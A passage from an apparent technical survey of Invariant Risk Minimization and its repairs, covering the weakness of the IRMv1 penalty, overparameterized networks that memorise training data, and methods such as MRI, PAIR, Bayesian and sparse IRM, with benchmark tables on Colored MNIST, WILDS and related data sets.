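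A combination of spurious features may match across one group by chance, but it is unlikely to match across the next. With high probability, each round therefore removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions and keeps all the invariant ones. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 spurious dimensions. Chen and colleagues also prove that the older methods can still fail under the random covariances. With at most $d_s$ environments, IRM's constraint still allows a predictor that uses only spurious features, and in some cases any classifier with high enough training accuracy does no better than chance once the spurious means reverse.

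Chen and colleagues mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumptions, but they consider it too dependent on the exact model to be useful. Their own method has a similar weakness, because it is suitable only when the distribution of the invariant features given the label is the same in every environment. That was not the case in the original two-hospital example.

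Knowing the variables in advance also reduces the number of environments needed. If the features in the worked example were separate measurements, a method that selects variables could not form the direction $(1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$. The best weights on the two spurious features are $(4, 0)$ in one environment and $(0, 2)$ in the other, so two environments would be enough to reject every subset that contains either feature.

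Recent work focuses less on how many environments there are and more on how they differ. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions for identifying the invariant variables in its model. First, leaving out a truly invariant variable must make the relation to the target unstable. Second, adding a spurious variable must also make it unstable. Third, spurious variables must be unable to compensate exactly for omitted invariant ones. The combined feature in the worked example is a similar coincidence, in which two unstable relations offset each other.

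*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) defines a measure of environment diversity for classification. In a model where environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features, zero diversity makes it impossible to identify the invariant features, however much data there is. The paper's main criterion requires enough environments to cover every direction of spurious variation, but fewer can be enough if that variation is limited or structured. For example, if changing one scanner setting moved 1,000 spurious features along a single line, two hospitals with different settings would be enough to identify the line. A predictor that ignores variation along that line would stay stable at other hospitals as long as they differ only along the same line.

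When more than one set of features is invariant across the environments, a method can at least report the ambiguity. Wu and colleagues simulated three problems with two features and 200 observations per environment. In each, two sets of features were invariant across the first two environments. In the first problem, one set contained a single feature and the other contained both, and their Bayesian method divided its probability between them. IRM would return whichever set had the lower training risk. In the other two problems, a third environment left only one set invariant. In one of these, that set contained both features, so choosing the smaller set isn't always safer.

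## Whether the practical penalty measures invariance

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, which is weaker than IRM's original constraint. A better algorithm could fix IRM's failures if they come from this shortcut, but not if they come from the constraint itself. Kamath and colleagues separate the two explanations with a model small enough to solve exactly.

### The two-bit model

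The model reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and the color bit $X_2$ differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies by environment. We write an environment as $(\alpha, \beta_e)$. The loss is half the squared error, so always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5.

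The original Colored MNIST corresponds to training on (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). There, the full constraint and the scalar one (IRMv1 with unlimited $\lambda$) both select a rule that uses only the digit. But they select different rules when the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). The table gives the predictions when the digit bit is 1, and the losses in both training environments and in a test environment, (0.1, 0.9), where color usually indicates the wrong label.

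| Method | Prediction, color 1 | Prediction, color −1 | Loss, (0.1, 0.2) | Loss, (0.1, 0.25) | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar $w$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The ERM predictor shown actually has a test loss of 0.30. The published 0.28 is its loss at (0.1, 0.8). The ranking is the same.)

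Scalar IRM puts more weight on the color bit than ERM does (0.33 instead of 0.25). Raising $\lambda$ gradually moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution to the scalar IRM solution, so a stronger penalty makes the predictor less stable here.

All three predictors have the same sign as the digit bit, so each would classify 90% of cases correctly in every environment. They differ only in the probabilities they assign. This difference matters to a doctor who acts on the predicted probability of disease, but not to a program that uses only a yes or no.

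### Why the scalar condition is weaker

With squared error, a predictor $f$ meets the full constraint if, in every environment and for every value $h$, the average label among cases with prediction $h$ is $h$. The scalar condition is a single equation per environment, $\mathbb{E}[f\,(Y - f)] = 0$, in which errors at different predictions can cancel. The scalar solution's errors cancel in this way. The table shows the average label when the digit bit is 1.

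| Environment | Color 1 (prediction 0.956) | Color −1 (prediction 0.294) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| (0.1, 0.25) | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.000 | 0.976 |

The prediction is always too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. These two errors cancel, even in the test environment, when weighted by the size of the prediction and by how often each case occurs. The IRMv1 penalty computed on test data would therefore be zero, even though the predictor's loss has more than doubled.

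The same algebra shows why more environments don't help. For a rule $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$, let $c = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$. The scalar condition is then

$$a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2a_1a_2\,c\,b_e = c\,a_1 + b_e\,a_2.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the equation for another leaves $a_2(2c\,a_1 - 1) = 0$. If $a_2 = 0$, the solutions are the zero predictor and the digit rule $cX_1$. Otherwise $a_1 = 1/(2c)$, and

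$$a_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4c^2}}.$$

These two false solutions don't depend on $b_e$, so they meet the condition for every color error rate. Two environments already rule out everything the scalar condition can rule out.

More environments can still affect which solution has the lowest training loss. The false solution with a positive color weight has a lower loss than the digit rule when the average $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.71, the digit rule has the lowest loss. Adding environments with reversed colors would therefore help, but it would also make ERM rely less on color.

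The square root is real only if $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Léon Bottou, who helped introduce IRM, supplied this derivation. The original Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, which is outside both ranges, so IRMv1's success there depended partly on the level of label noise. With logistic loss, the same failure occurs when $\alpha$ is below 0.077. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models doesn't apply, because flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise.

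Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on colored digits, using 100 random combinations of settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. On the failure case, the two methods did about equally well, although the exact solutions predict that IRMv1 should do worse. The network with the best training objective was no better there than always predicting zero. The predicted failure was clearer when the network processed digit and color separately, as the two-bit model does.

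### Problems with the full constraint

Two other problems would remain even if an algorithm enforced the full constraint perfectly. One is that an invariant predictor's loss can vary between environments, so IRM can pick the wrong rule in the previous section's example with two invariant rules. In some new environments, the chosen rule's input equals zero more often, so it rarely gives any information about the label, even though the relation between them is unchanged.

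In that example, the whole distribution of the label given the feature is already stable, so requiring it to be stable doesn't help. Requiring the joint distribution of label and feature to be stable would help, because the loss would then be the same in every environment. But no predictor can meet that requirement when the share of each label differs between environments, so Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict.

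The other problem is sampling error. Kamath and colleagues start with three environments in which $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta_e$ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, then change these rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample. The best weight on the digit alone is now 0.510 in one environment, 0.490 in another and 0.498 in the third. No single weight on the digit is optimal in all three, so even scalar IRM returns the zero predictor.

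With only the first two of these environments, a useful linear rule still satisfies both scalar equations, but the small errors move its weight on digit from 0.5 to about 0.40 and its weight on color from 0 to about −0.08. Adding environments therefore makes the exact constraint harder to satisfy in a sample, although in theory it makes the constraint more informative.

IRMv1 handles sampling error better because its penalty allows small violations. In the three-environment example, it gives nearly the same predictor with and without the errors until $\lambda$ becomes large, when the predictor jumps to zero. Kamath and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but there is no established way to choose it. They also suggest allowing $w$ to be slightly worse than the best predictor in each environment, but leave open how to do this in practice.

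A small penalty doesn't prove invariance either. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that with little data per environment, IRMv1's penalty can be close to zero even when the predictions aren't invariant. Their alternative keeps IRM's two levels of optimization. It adapts a copy of the network to one environment, measures the copy's risk in the others, and updates the original network to lower those risks and make them more equal. They report better results than IRMv1, but their method doesn't exactly solve IRM's problem either, because the adaptation step changes the whole network and not just $w$.

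### Reversing the condition

Huh and Baidya (2022) argue in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* that IRM's constraint does not simplify well. The full version compares the average label with the prediction, which serves as the same standard in every environment. The scalar version compares $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ with $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. Both can change between environments, so the condition does not require any quantity to stay constant.

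MRI uses a proposed "conservation law" that reverses the roles of label and prediction in IRM. IRM keeps the average label for each prediction the same in every environment, while MRI keeps the average prediction for each label the same. The practical form of MRI requires only that $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ be equal in all environments. In the two-bit model, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = c\,a_1 + b_e\,a_2$, which is constant across environments only if the color weight $a_2$ is zero. Minimizing the risk under this constraint gives the digit rule.

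For linear mixtures of invariant and spurious features, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes all $d_s$ spurious dimensions if there are more than $d_s$ environments in general position. IRM needs the same number in the Gaussian model, but the proof for MRI doesn't require Gaussian features. However, MRI assumes that the label and the invariant features each have the same distribution in every environment.

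The original two-hospital example violates this assumption. In it, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = s\,(a_1 + 2a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the weights on the exposure and the test reading. This is equal in both hospitals only if $a_1 = -2a_2$, and the best such rule predicts zero for everyone. Under the full form of MRI, by contrast, every linear rule passes, because the average prediction given $Y$ is $(a_1/2 + a_2)Y$ in both hospitals. MRI's practical form therefore also differs from its full form, on a problem where IRMv1's penalty identifies the causal rule.

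Huh and Baidya compared the methods on Colored MNIST, a version of it with less label noise, and images of two overlapping wave patterns, where the orientation of the coarse pattern is the invariant feature. They trained IRMv1 and MRI both with an ordinary penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that adds a term to correct for constraint violations that persist during training. Each cell gives test accuracy and test risk.

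| Method | Wave patterns | Colored MNIST | Less label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50%, 1.16 | 10%, 1.44 | 80%, 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 52%, 0.69 | 23%, 0.69 | 52%, 0.69 |
| IRMv1, Lagrangian | 77%, 0.51 | 66%, 0.69 | 91%, 0.47 |
| MRI, penalty | 85%, 0.46 | 63%, 0.66 | 86%, 0.40 |
| MRI, Lagrangian | 86%, 0.47 | 65%, 0.64 | 90%, 0.29 |
| ERM without the spurious correlation | 86%, 0.47 | 74%, 0.58 | 94%, 0.24 |

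A model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a risk of 0.69. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often ended up making this prediction. The Lagrangian raised its accuracy by 25 to 43 points without changing the condition, so much of IRMv1's disadvantage came from the training method. With the Lagrangian, IRMv1 was about as accurate as MRI on both versions of Colored MNIST, but its risk was higher. As in the two-bit model, a predictor's reliance on color may not show in its accuracy.

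### Adding a second penalty

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the training loss and the penalty as competing objectives. In the two-bit failure case, the false solution and the digit rule both have zero penalty, but the false solution has a lower training loss, so no value or schedule of $\lambda$ can give the digit rule a lower IRMv1 objective.

Chen and colleagues address this by adding the V-REx penalty on differences in risk. The false solution's loss is $0.25 - 0.165\,b_e$, which changes with the color error rate, whereas the digit rule's loss is always 0.18. They prove that in the two-bit model, requiring both penalties to be zero allows exactly the same predictors as the full IRM constraint. With the training environments above, the digit rule has the lower total objective only when the weight on the variance exceeds about 610.

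This repair also assumes equal noise across environments, as REx does. In the original two-hospital example, no linear rule satisfies both conditions, because the only two that meet the scalar condition have twice the risk in one hospital as in the other.

A third objective makes the weights harder to choose. A fixed weighted sum also can't reach every Pareto optimal solution, where improving one objective must worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore train with the ordinary loss first, then use their optimizer, PAIR, to adjust the weights as training continues, according to a preference set in advance. The table gives test accuracy in percent on Colored MNIST and on the version that corresponds to the failure case.

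| Method | Colored MNIST | Failure case |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 90 |

V-REx alone accounts for most of the improvement over IRMv1. PAIR improves on V-REx by less than a point on each task, which is within the spread between runs. However, PAIR offers a way to avoid an exhaustive search for weights, since it matched or beat the best fixed weights that Chen and colleagues found.

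Using the penalties to choose among trained models raised IRMv1's accuracy from 9.9% to 24.2% on the Colored MNIST environment with reversed colors. But guessing would score 50%, so choosing settings without test data remains a problem.

### Batch size, evaluation and two-level training

Some differences between published methods come from how researchers train and test them. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, point out that most Colored MNIST experiments follow the original in using all 50,000 training images at every step. When they instead used batches of about 1,000 for seven methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the methods became harder to tell apart. However, they tuned the settings for small batches and kept the original ones for full batches, so batch size may not explain the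 whole gain.

They also replaced the single test environment with 19, with 5% to 95% of colors reversed. When 90% of colors are reversed, the game between environments scores highest, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. When fewer than 40% are reversed, the order is the opposite. With full batches, the difference between the best and worst environment was 8.8 points for the game, 4.4 for Fishr and 3.4 for IRMv1. A single test environment can therefore make the least stable method look best.

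Zhang and colleagues then propose BLOC-IRM, which returns to two-level training. For each environment, the algorithm takes one gradient step on a separate copy of $w$, then averages the copies. It then updates $\Phi$ to reduce the sum of the averaged predictor's risk and a penalty on the gradient with respect to all of $w$ in each environment. If $w$ is linear, this larger gradient adds little in principle, because using a scalar $w$ already allows the same predictors. Adding it to IRMv1 without the two-level training made no clear difference on Colored MNIST (68.4% compared with 68.3%).

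On the failure case, BLOC-IRM had an average accuracy of 84.2%, compared with 83.1% for ERM and 76.9% for IRMv1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BLOC-IRM's advantage over ERM is small. Their result supports the prediction that IRMv1 does worse than ERM here. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found IRMv1 slightly ahead in the reversed environment, and Kamath and colleagues found no difference. In all these experiments, IRMv1 fell well short of the best invariant rule.

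### Results on real data

The repairs help much less on ordinary photographs. On PACS, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 70.3% for BLOC-IRM and 70.0% for ERM. On VLCS, the averages are 63.6% and 63.2%. Three of the four environments in each average also appeared in training, so these scores mostly measure performance in familiar environments. On two-class versions of VLCS and Terra Incognita, Huh and Baidya found that MRI was 3 to 4 points less accurate than ERM, though its test risk was lower. They attribute the lack of clear improvement to environments that barely overlap.

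Chen and colleagues had more success on WILDS. The table shows five of their six tasks, with the same measures as before.

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | Both penalties, fixed weights | Both penalties, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors in tissue slides | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
| Animals in photographs | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
| Land use in satellite images | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
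| Genetic changes in cell images | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |
| Toxic online comments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |

Combining the penalties recovers nearly all of the performance IRMv1 lost on cell images and most of what it lost on animals, even with fixed weights. This suggests that penalizing instability need not produce scores as low as IRMv1's on those tasks. But ERM still scores higher on both, and the difference on tumors is smaller than the spread between runs. The clearest gains over ERM are on satellite images, at about 3 points, and on toxic comments, where earlier gains came partly from sampling a rare group more often.

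The repairs fix much of what is wrong with IRMv1 on problems built to expose its flaws, where the spurious feature is known and its relation to the label changes sharply. On real data, they mostly bring it back to about ERM's level. They also don't solve the problems with the full constraint, since better optimization doesn't reveal which of two invariant rules will work in an unseen environment.

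## Whether networks that fit their training data perfectly can be invariant

Penalties on risks or gradients work only while some training loss remains to compare. An overparameterized model has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, so it can push its loss close to zero on every training example. The risks are then equal in all environments, and the gradients and their variances vanish, whatever features the model uses. The nonlinear failure theorem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also involves a penalty near zero, but it assumes unlimited data, which no network can memorize.

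### How the penalty disappears

The logistic loss of a case is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the model's output times the label, which is 1 or −1. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose two training environments have two images each, and the digit always matches the label. The color, also 1 or −1, matches the label in three images. The fourth image, in the second environment, has label 1, color −1, and a stray mark that appears in no other image.

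A model can ignore the digit and output $k \times (\text{color} + 1.5 \times \text{mark})$, where $\text{mark}$ is 1 if the mark is present and 0 otherwise. The margin is $k$ for three images and $k/2$ for the fourth. All four predictions are correct for any positive $k$, so training keeps increasing $k$ to lower the loss.

| $k$ | Sum of risks | Sum of IRMv1 penalties | Variance of risks (V-REx) |
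|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.00033 |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.00029 | 0.000003 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.00000005 | 0.0000000001 |

If a new environment reverses the colors and has no stray marks, this model gets every image wrong. A model that uses only the digit can also bring both penalties to zero, so in the limit the penalties do not favor it over the first model.

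Noisy labels make this worse. On Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model that uses only the digit can't get its average loss below about 0.56. A network that memorizes the flipped labels can bring both its loss and its penalty to zero, so its objective is lower at every $\lambda$.

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that any model with zero training loss solves both IRM's original problem and IRMv1. The loss can't be negative, so a predictor with zero risk in every environment is optimal in all of them. The penalty also becomes small before the fit is perfect because, under the smoothness condition of Yoshida and Slavakis, a low total risk implies a low penalty.

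Lin and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images with ERM and measured the penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use color, then fell to zero as they memorized the images. At that point, 60% to 70% of test predictions still depended on color. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with fewer images. When Lin and colleagues applied the penalties of IRMv1 and REx during training, these also fell to zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on color.

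*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a linear model has the same problem once its features outnumber its training cases. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the cases, a model that ignores every invariant feature can reach zero loss and zero penalty, however the environments differ. In experiments with 50,000 Colored MNIST images, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 68.5% to 60.2% as the network's layers widened from 160 to 640 units. With 20,000 images, it fell by about 27 points.

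### Why a perfect fit can rule out invariance

A penalty that doesn't vanish might seem to be enough. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no penalty can help as long as the classifier interpolates, meaning that it fits all its training data. In their model, the labels 1 and −1 are equally common, and the $d$ inputs in environment $e$ follow

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta_e\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

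The invariant signal $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The spurious signal $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to $\mu_c$ and has a strength $\theta_e$ that varies between −1 and 1 across environments. The two training environments have $N_1$ and $N_2$ cases, for a total of $N$. The robust error of a linear classifier is its highest error rate over all values of $\theta$ in that range.

The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the two labels with some room to spare. Every training case must lie on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of more than $\gamma$ times the typical length of the noise. Set $\theta_1 = 1$, and let $\theta_2$ be anything that isn't too negative. For any small enough $\gamma$ and more than 65 cases per environment, there are then signal strengths and a number of inputs for which three things hold, each with at least 99% probability:

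- A particular algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is as low as desired.
- Simply averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that separates the training data.
- Any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data, and that separates them with margin $\gamma$, has a robust error of at least 50%.

Using $\mu_c$ as the weights gives an invariant classifier that separates the data. But $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, and no algorithm can reliably distinguish this classifier from others that separate the data equally well.

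The reason is that, with many inputs, each case has its own long noise vector, nearly perpendicular to all the others. Any part of the classifier that is not a combination of training cases has almost no effect on new cases, so we can write the classifier as $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. The margin of case $i$ then comes mostly from its own noise, in proportion to $\beta_i$. To give every case a margin, the weights $\beta_i$ in the first environment must have a clearly positive sum. Leaving out noise, the classifier's reliance on the two signals is

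$$w \cdot \mu_c \approx \|\mu_c\|^2 \sum_i \beta_i, \qquad w \cdot \mu_s \approx \|\mu_s\|^2 \Big(\theta_1 \sum_{i \in 1} \beta_i + \theta_2 \sum_{i \in 2} \beta_i\Big).$$

Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. The classifier can avoid the spurious signal only if the first environment's weights sum to zero, which would leave many of its cases without a margin. With 800 cases in the first environment, 100 in the second, equal weights and a spurious signal twice as long as the invariant one, $w \cdot \mu_s$ is about 3.6 times $w \cdot \mu_c$. The two signals cancel when $\theta = -0.28$, so the classifier does no better than guessing there, and it does worse than guessing when $\theta$ is lower.

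The theorem applies to every learning method, including those with no penalty. REx, calibration in every environment, and matching features given the label all require $w \cdot \mu_s = 0$ in this model, so an interpolating classifier fails all three.

However, the theorem shows only that large networks fail in some settings. Its construction uses a number of inputs that grows at least as fast as $N^2$, on the order of 800,000 for 900 cases. For small margins, it also needs a spurious signal much stronger than the invariant one. If the second environment is large and reverses the spurious relation, the two environments can offset each other, as they do under ERM.

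Wald and colleagues also study linear models trained with logistic loss and a small penalty on the size of the weights. They prove that as the weight penalty goes to zero, the IRMv1 solution approaches the separating classifier with the largest margin. Ordinary training (ERM) with the same loss approaches the same classifier, so the two methods are equivalent in this limit.

The simulations fit this prediction. With 800 and 100 cases and few inputs, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had much lower robust error than ERM. Once there were more than about 100 inputs, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. Two of them, CORAL and a related method that matches feature distributions, still separated the data and failed, even though they don't maximize the margin.

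### Learning features and invariance on different data

The algorithm that succeeds in the theorem splits the data from each environment in half. It first uses one half to fit a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which may interpolate. It then uses the other half to choose just two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and returns $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2$. This combined classifier must give cases with label 1 the same average score in both environments.

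For example, let $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$. Apart from noise, the first stage gives $w_1 = \mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2 = \mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. The second stage selects $a_1 = -0.5$ and $a_2 = 1$, so the combination is $0.5\mu_c$, with no spurious part. The negative weight pushes the first environment's first-stage training examples toward the wrong label, whereas an interpolating classifier must label them all correctly.

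This remedy removes the cause of the problem because a model with two adjustable numbers can't satisfy the constraint by memorizing hundreds of new cases. In the simulations, the V-REx penalty stopped working when applied to the whole classifier. The two-stage method used the same penalty in its second stage and kept its robust accuracy as the number of inputs grew. Even with the data split, canceling $d_s$ independent spurious directions with one classifier per environment generally takes more than $d_s$ environments, as it does for IRM.

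Wald and colleagues also tried the method on Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious feature. They passed 4,795 training images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, converted its 512 features into between 50 and 2,500 random combinations, and trained only a linear classifier. The penalty was meant to reduce the gap between the shares of waterbirds missed on land and water backgrounds. With one-stage training, it did so only below about 1,000 random features, where the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. With two-stage training, it narrowed the gap by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

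Both stages of this experiment used the whole training set, so the improvement shows the benefit of having only two numbers to choose in the second stage. The experiment didn't test whether using separate data would increase that improvement.

### Averaging over many predictors

Lin and colleagues keep a single stage but replace the predictor $w$ with a probability distribution over predictors. Given the features $\Phi$, their method, Bayesian IRM, estimates a distribution $q$ from the pooled data and a distribution $q^e$ from each environment. The penalty for environment $e$ is

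$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q^e}\big[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\big].$$

The penalty is large when predictors fitted to one environment do much better there than predictors fitted to all of them. When data are scarce, the distributions over predictors are wide, so one predictor that happens to fit perfectly can't bring the penalty to zero. To save time, the method obtains each environment's distribution $q^e$ from the shared distribution $q$ with a single gradient step. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for a small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18.

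The table gives test accuracy in percent on Colored MNIST for different numbers of training images.

| Method | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| ERM without the spurious color | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Simpler ways to prevent overfitting helped much less. With 10,000 images, combining early stopping with stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Bayesian IRM's training accuracy was 66.7%, nearly the same as its test accuracy, so it had not memorized the flipped labels.

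Even so, Bayesian IRM only delays the point at which the penalty vanishes. Both terms of the penalty are close to zero if the features separate the training cases so widely that almost every predictor in both distributions fits them. With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.5% as the layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units, while REx's fell from 55.2% to 32.4%.

Bayesian IRM can also help when the model cannot fit its training data perfectly. In a simulated regression with four inputs, cutting the data from 5,000 cases to 500 raised IRMv1's squared error from 2.2 to 13.8, but Bayesian IRM's only from 1.8 to 3.9. A linear model with four inputs cannot fit 500 noisy cases exactly, so here the method must be reducing the effect of sampling error, which also makes the exact IRM constraint fragile. The gain may not appear on ordinary photographs, since Bayesian IRM did no better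 than ERM when Yoshida and Slavakis tested it on PACS.

Yoshida and Slavakis's penalty, which squares the gradient for each example before averaging, doesn't solve the problem either, because each gradient is near zero when every example's loss is near zero. For the four images above at $k = 10$, its squared-gradient terms sum to 0.00056, compared with 0.00029 for IRMv1.

### Limiting the number of weights

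Zhou and colleagues limit how many of the network's weights can be active at any point in training. Their method, sparse IRM, learns which weights to activate while minimizing the IRMv1 or REx objective. The idea is that a small enough subnetwork can't hold all the spurious and random features it would need to memorize the data, so it has to use the invariant ones.

They state a theorem for linear models: if the limit equals the number of invariant features, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), calls its own result the "first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of this formulation, which implies that the original proof has a flaw.

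On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images, sparse IRMv1's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.6% as the layers widened from 160 to 640 units, while ordinary IRMv1's fell. Zhou and colleagues then used ResNet-18 on two harder data sets. Colored Object places objects on colored backgrounds, and CIFARMNIST joins a photograph to a digit. The spurious feature is the background color in the first and the digit in the second. It matches the label in 99.9% of images in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% at test. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

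| Method | Colored Object | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 39.5 ± 0.4 |
| Sparse network, no penalty | 54.4 ± 0.4 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |
| IRMv1 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 51.3 ± 3.0 |
| IRMv1, weights removed after training | 58.4 ± 0.9 | 56.7 ± 2.3 |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 59.3 ± 0.8 |
| Sparse IRMv1 | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 63.9 ± 0.4 |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9 ± 0.3 | 83.7 ± 1.5 |

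Sparsity without the invariance penalty barely improves on ERM, so sparsity helps by keeping the penalty effective. Removing weights only after training works less well, probably because the full network has already learned to rely on the spurious feature.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to predict an image's color from the features learned on Colored MNIST. It was right 89% of the time with IRMv1's features and 50% of the time with sparse IRMv1's, which is no better than guessing.

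A sparsity limit addresses the cause if it is strict enough to prevent memorization. If the remaining weights can still fit every training example, the penalty vanishes as before. The right limit depends on the number of invariant features, which the user doesn't know. However, Zhou and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to the choice of limit.

### Starting from rich features

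Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) describe a related difficulty in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, arguing that many penalties are either too strong to optimize reliably or too weak to have the intended effect. They therefore give the network a wide range of potentially useful features before applying any penalty. They train in several rounds, each discouraging reliance on features found earlier, and then train one network to represent the features from all the rounds. Starting from this network helped six methods on Colored MNIST and improved results on the WILDS tumor task.

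Rich features make it more likely that an invariant feature is available when the penalty takes effect, and that a simple predictor can use it. They don't stop the penalty from vanishing if the whole network then trains until it fits every training example. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore delays this unless something else limits the final fit.

One way to limit it is to freeze the features of a pretrained network and apply the penalty only to its last layer. This leaves far fewer weights to fit, but freezing alone isn't enough. In the Waterbirds experiment, the one-stage classifier was also a single layer on frozen features, and the penalty still failed at about 1,000 features. The last layer also needs few features relative to the number of cases, a strict limit on how many it can use, or a second stage like that of Wald and colleagues. Even then, a penalty on the last layer can't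 recover an invariant feature that pretraining didn't capture.

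## Which distribution shifts reward invariance

ERM may do well on ordinary photographs because relying on stable features sacrifices too much accuracy, or because these photographs lack the kind of shift that makes stable features worthwhile. When Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM, they expected ERM to do well on images that people label by eye. Data sets often combine the judgments of several annotators, which makes the label almost a fixed function of the image. Some rule then has zero error in every environment, and ERM can find it by seeking zero training error. But eliminating all the other rules that fit the training data may take data from many environments.

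They expected invariance to help on anti-causal problems, in which the target causes the inputs, as when a tumor affects an X-ray. It isn't always clear which problems are anti-causal. For MNIST, one can argue that the digit a writer had in mind caused the pixels, or that the pixels caused an annotator to choose the label. Either way, ERM's success depends on whether the relation between pixels and label changes across environments.

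### How much data ERM and IRM need

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) formalized this expectation as theorems in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. Their learner chooses from $K$ candidate predictors whose losses are at most $L$ and whose penalty gradients are at most $L'$. ERM picks the candidate with the lowest training risk, while IRM considers only candidates whose penalty is below a small tolerance $\epsilon$.

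Under covariate shift, the best predictor from all the inputs is the same everywhere, so both methods aim for the same answer. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough for ERM to have

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

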